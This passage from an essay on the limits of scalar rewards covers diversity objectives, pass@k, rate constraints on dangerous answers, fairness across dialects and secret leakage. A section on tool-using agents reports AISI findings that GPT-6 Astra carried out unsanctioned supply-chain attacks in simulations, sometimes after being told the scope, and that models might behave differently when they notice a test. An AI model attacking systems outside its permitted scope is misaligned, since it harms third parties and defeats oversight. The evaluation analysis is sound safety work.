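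A designer can instead multiply each answer's reward by its average distance from the other answers in a batch. GX-Chen and colleagues object that such bonuses can give a varied but poor policy a higher score than a better one. Suppose two answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and a third is wrong and earns 0. Each batch contains two answers, and the distance is 1 between different answers and 0 between identical ones. A policy that always gives the same correct answer then scores 0, while one that gives each correct answer 5% of the time and the wrong one 90% of the time scores 0.095 on average.

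A related aim is pass@k, or success in at least one of k attempts. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each with probability 0.4. With one attempt per problem, the first model averages 50% and the second 40%. With five attempts, the first model still solves 50%, but the second solves 92%.

On a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success in one attempt. This rises with p, so both rank policies in the same order. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k with one reward always has a deterministic optimum, so maximizing it doesn't guarantee variety.

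Their own objective, which scores several draws under each of several possible rewards, does guarantee it. When the rewards aren't equally likely, the number of draws controls how far the policy spreads out. Suppose 80% of users want one answer and 20% want another. Always giving the first answer maximises expected reward. With two draws, the best policy under their objective gives the first answer 80% of the time, and with five, 59%. More draws can slow learning near the optimum, though. With two equally likely rewards, the objective is only about a sixth as curved there with ten draws as with two.

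They compared this method with ordinary training on an averaged reward in several experiments:

- In one, a small network wrote lists of integers. One reward favoured numbers that were odd or even like the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured the opposite. The two rewards cancelled on average, so ordinary training learned nothing, even with a diversity bonus. The new method started at about 50% accuracy with one sample and produced both kinds of answer as the number of samples grew.
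- In another, a language model solved mathematics problems under four rewards, each for correct answers of a different length. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The new method covered all four ranges and solved as many problems overall.
- A third trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with eight judges, of whom six, three or one knew the right answer. The model didn't know which judges to trust. The new method coped better with the errors than ordinary training did, and better than cautious scores such as the lowest of the eight.

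The experiment with judges is the most relevant to the claim that reward errors matter more than expressivity. Keeping several possible rewards separate reduced the damage from errors there, so a more expressive objective can help when the reward is inaccurate. The first experiment is less persuasive because its two rewards cancel by design.

### Limits on rates, equal treatment and secrets

Suppose one answer to a sensitive question is complete but includes a dangerous detail, and another omits that detail. The reward model scores them 1 and 0.9. If the reference policy gives each answer equally often and the KL penalty coefficient is β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the dangerous answer 73% of the time, but Alice wants it given at most 20% of the time.

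In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, every mixture tied at the critical penalty. The KL term breaks that tie, so subtracting 0.239 from the dangerous answer's score makes 20% the unique optimum, which is also the best policy under the constraint. For this kind of limit, a well-tuned scalar reward and a constrained objective can lead to the same policy.

The constrained objective still has an advantage: Alice can state the limit and let training find the penalty, as in the Lagrangian method. If the reference model gives the dangerous answer 70% of the time, training with the old penalty reduces that to 37%, while the penalty that meets her limit is 0.323. She also needs separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Drago and colleagues cite several earlier methods that collect feedback on each objective, including one by Dai and others from 2024, but say that these methods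 in effect reduce the problem to a single objective.

Equal treatment is harder to achieve by scoring answers alone. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request 30% of the time in one dialect and 10% of the time in another. A reward that ignores dialect multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor in both. If the reward halves the odds, the refusal rates become 18% and 5%, and the odds in the first dialect are still about 3.9 times those in the second. To equalise the rates, Alice has to measure them for each dialect and reward the same answer differently in each.

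A reply can leak a secret even if the leak isn't visible in that reply alone. Suppose Bob's hidden instructions contain a project's codename, and he says "no" to each wrong guess but declines to comment on the right one. Declining then confirms the guess. Detecting the leak requires comparing Bob's reply with the one he would have given if the codename had been different, as noninterference does. Alice can still select one safe policy by rewarding Bob for declining to comment on every guess.

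### Agents that use tools

A language model that browses the web or runs code acts on systems that the transcript may not fully describe. The same transcript could come from a simulated server or a real one, and a score based only on the transcript would be the same in both cases.

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the GPT-5.5 figure comes from a smaller set of tests. AISI had switched off the safeguards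 that normally block such activity, and warned that the models may have behaved differently if they noticed signs of a simulation.

These attacks aren't evidence of a limit on what scalar rewards can express. "Never attack a system outside the permitted scope" is a condition on each run, so an ordinary penalty can express it if the state records what is in scope. Some attacks continued after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, which points to a failure to learn or follow the rule.

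The rate is a property of the policy. Neither news report describes it as a chance constraint, but a developer could make it one by refusing to release a model whose rate exceeds some limit. Whether a model passed could then depend on what the rate counts. In an earlier incident, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is an average of 0.16 actions per run, with at least one in 8% of runs. These agents would meet a 10% limit on the share of runs with out-of-scope actions but exceed a limit of 0.1 on the average number per run.

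The number of runs matters too. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 299 independent runs without a failure. Small samples leave much more uncertainty, even when every result is the same. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated network attack in all 12 of its runs, after a setup error gave it more initial access than AISI intended. At the same 95% confidence level, its true success rate under those conditions could be as low as 78%.

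A limit on a rate also has to specify the tasks on which the rate is measured. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be correct because the evaluations used different tasks and counted different behaviour. A developer who set a limit on one rate could therefore approve a model that fails badly on the other.
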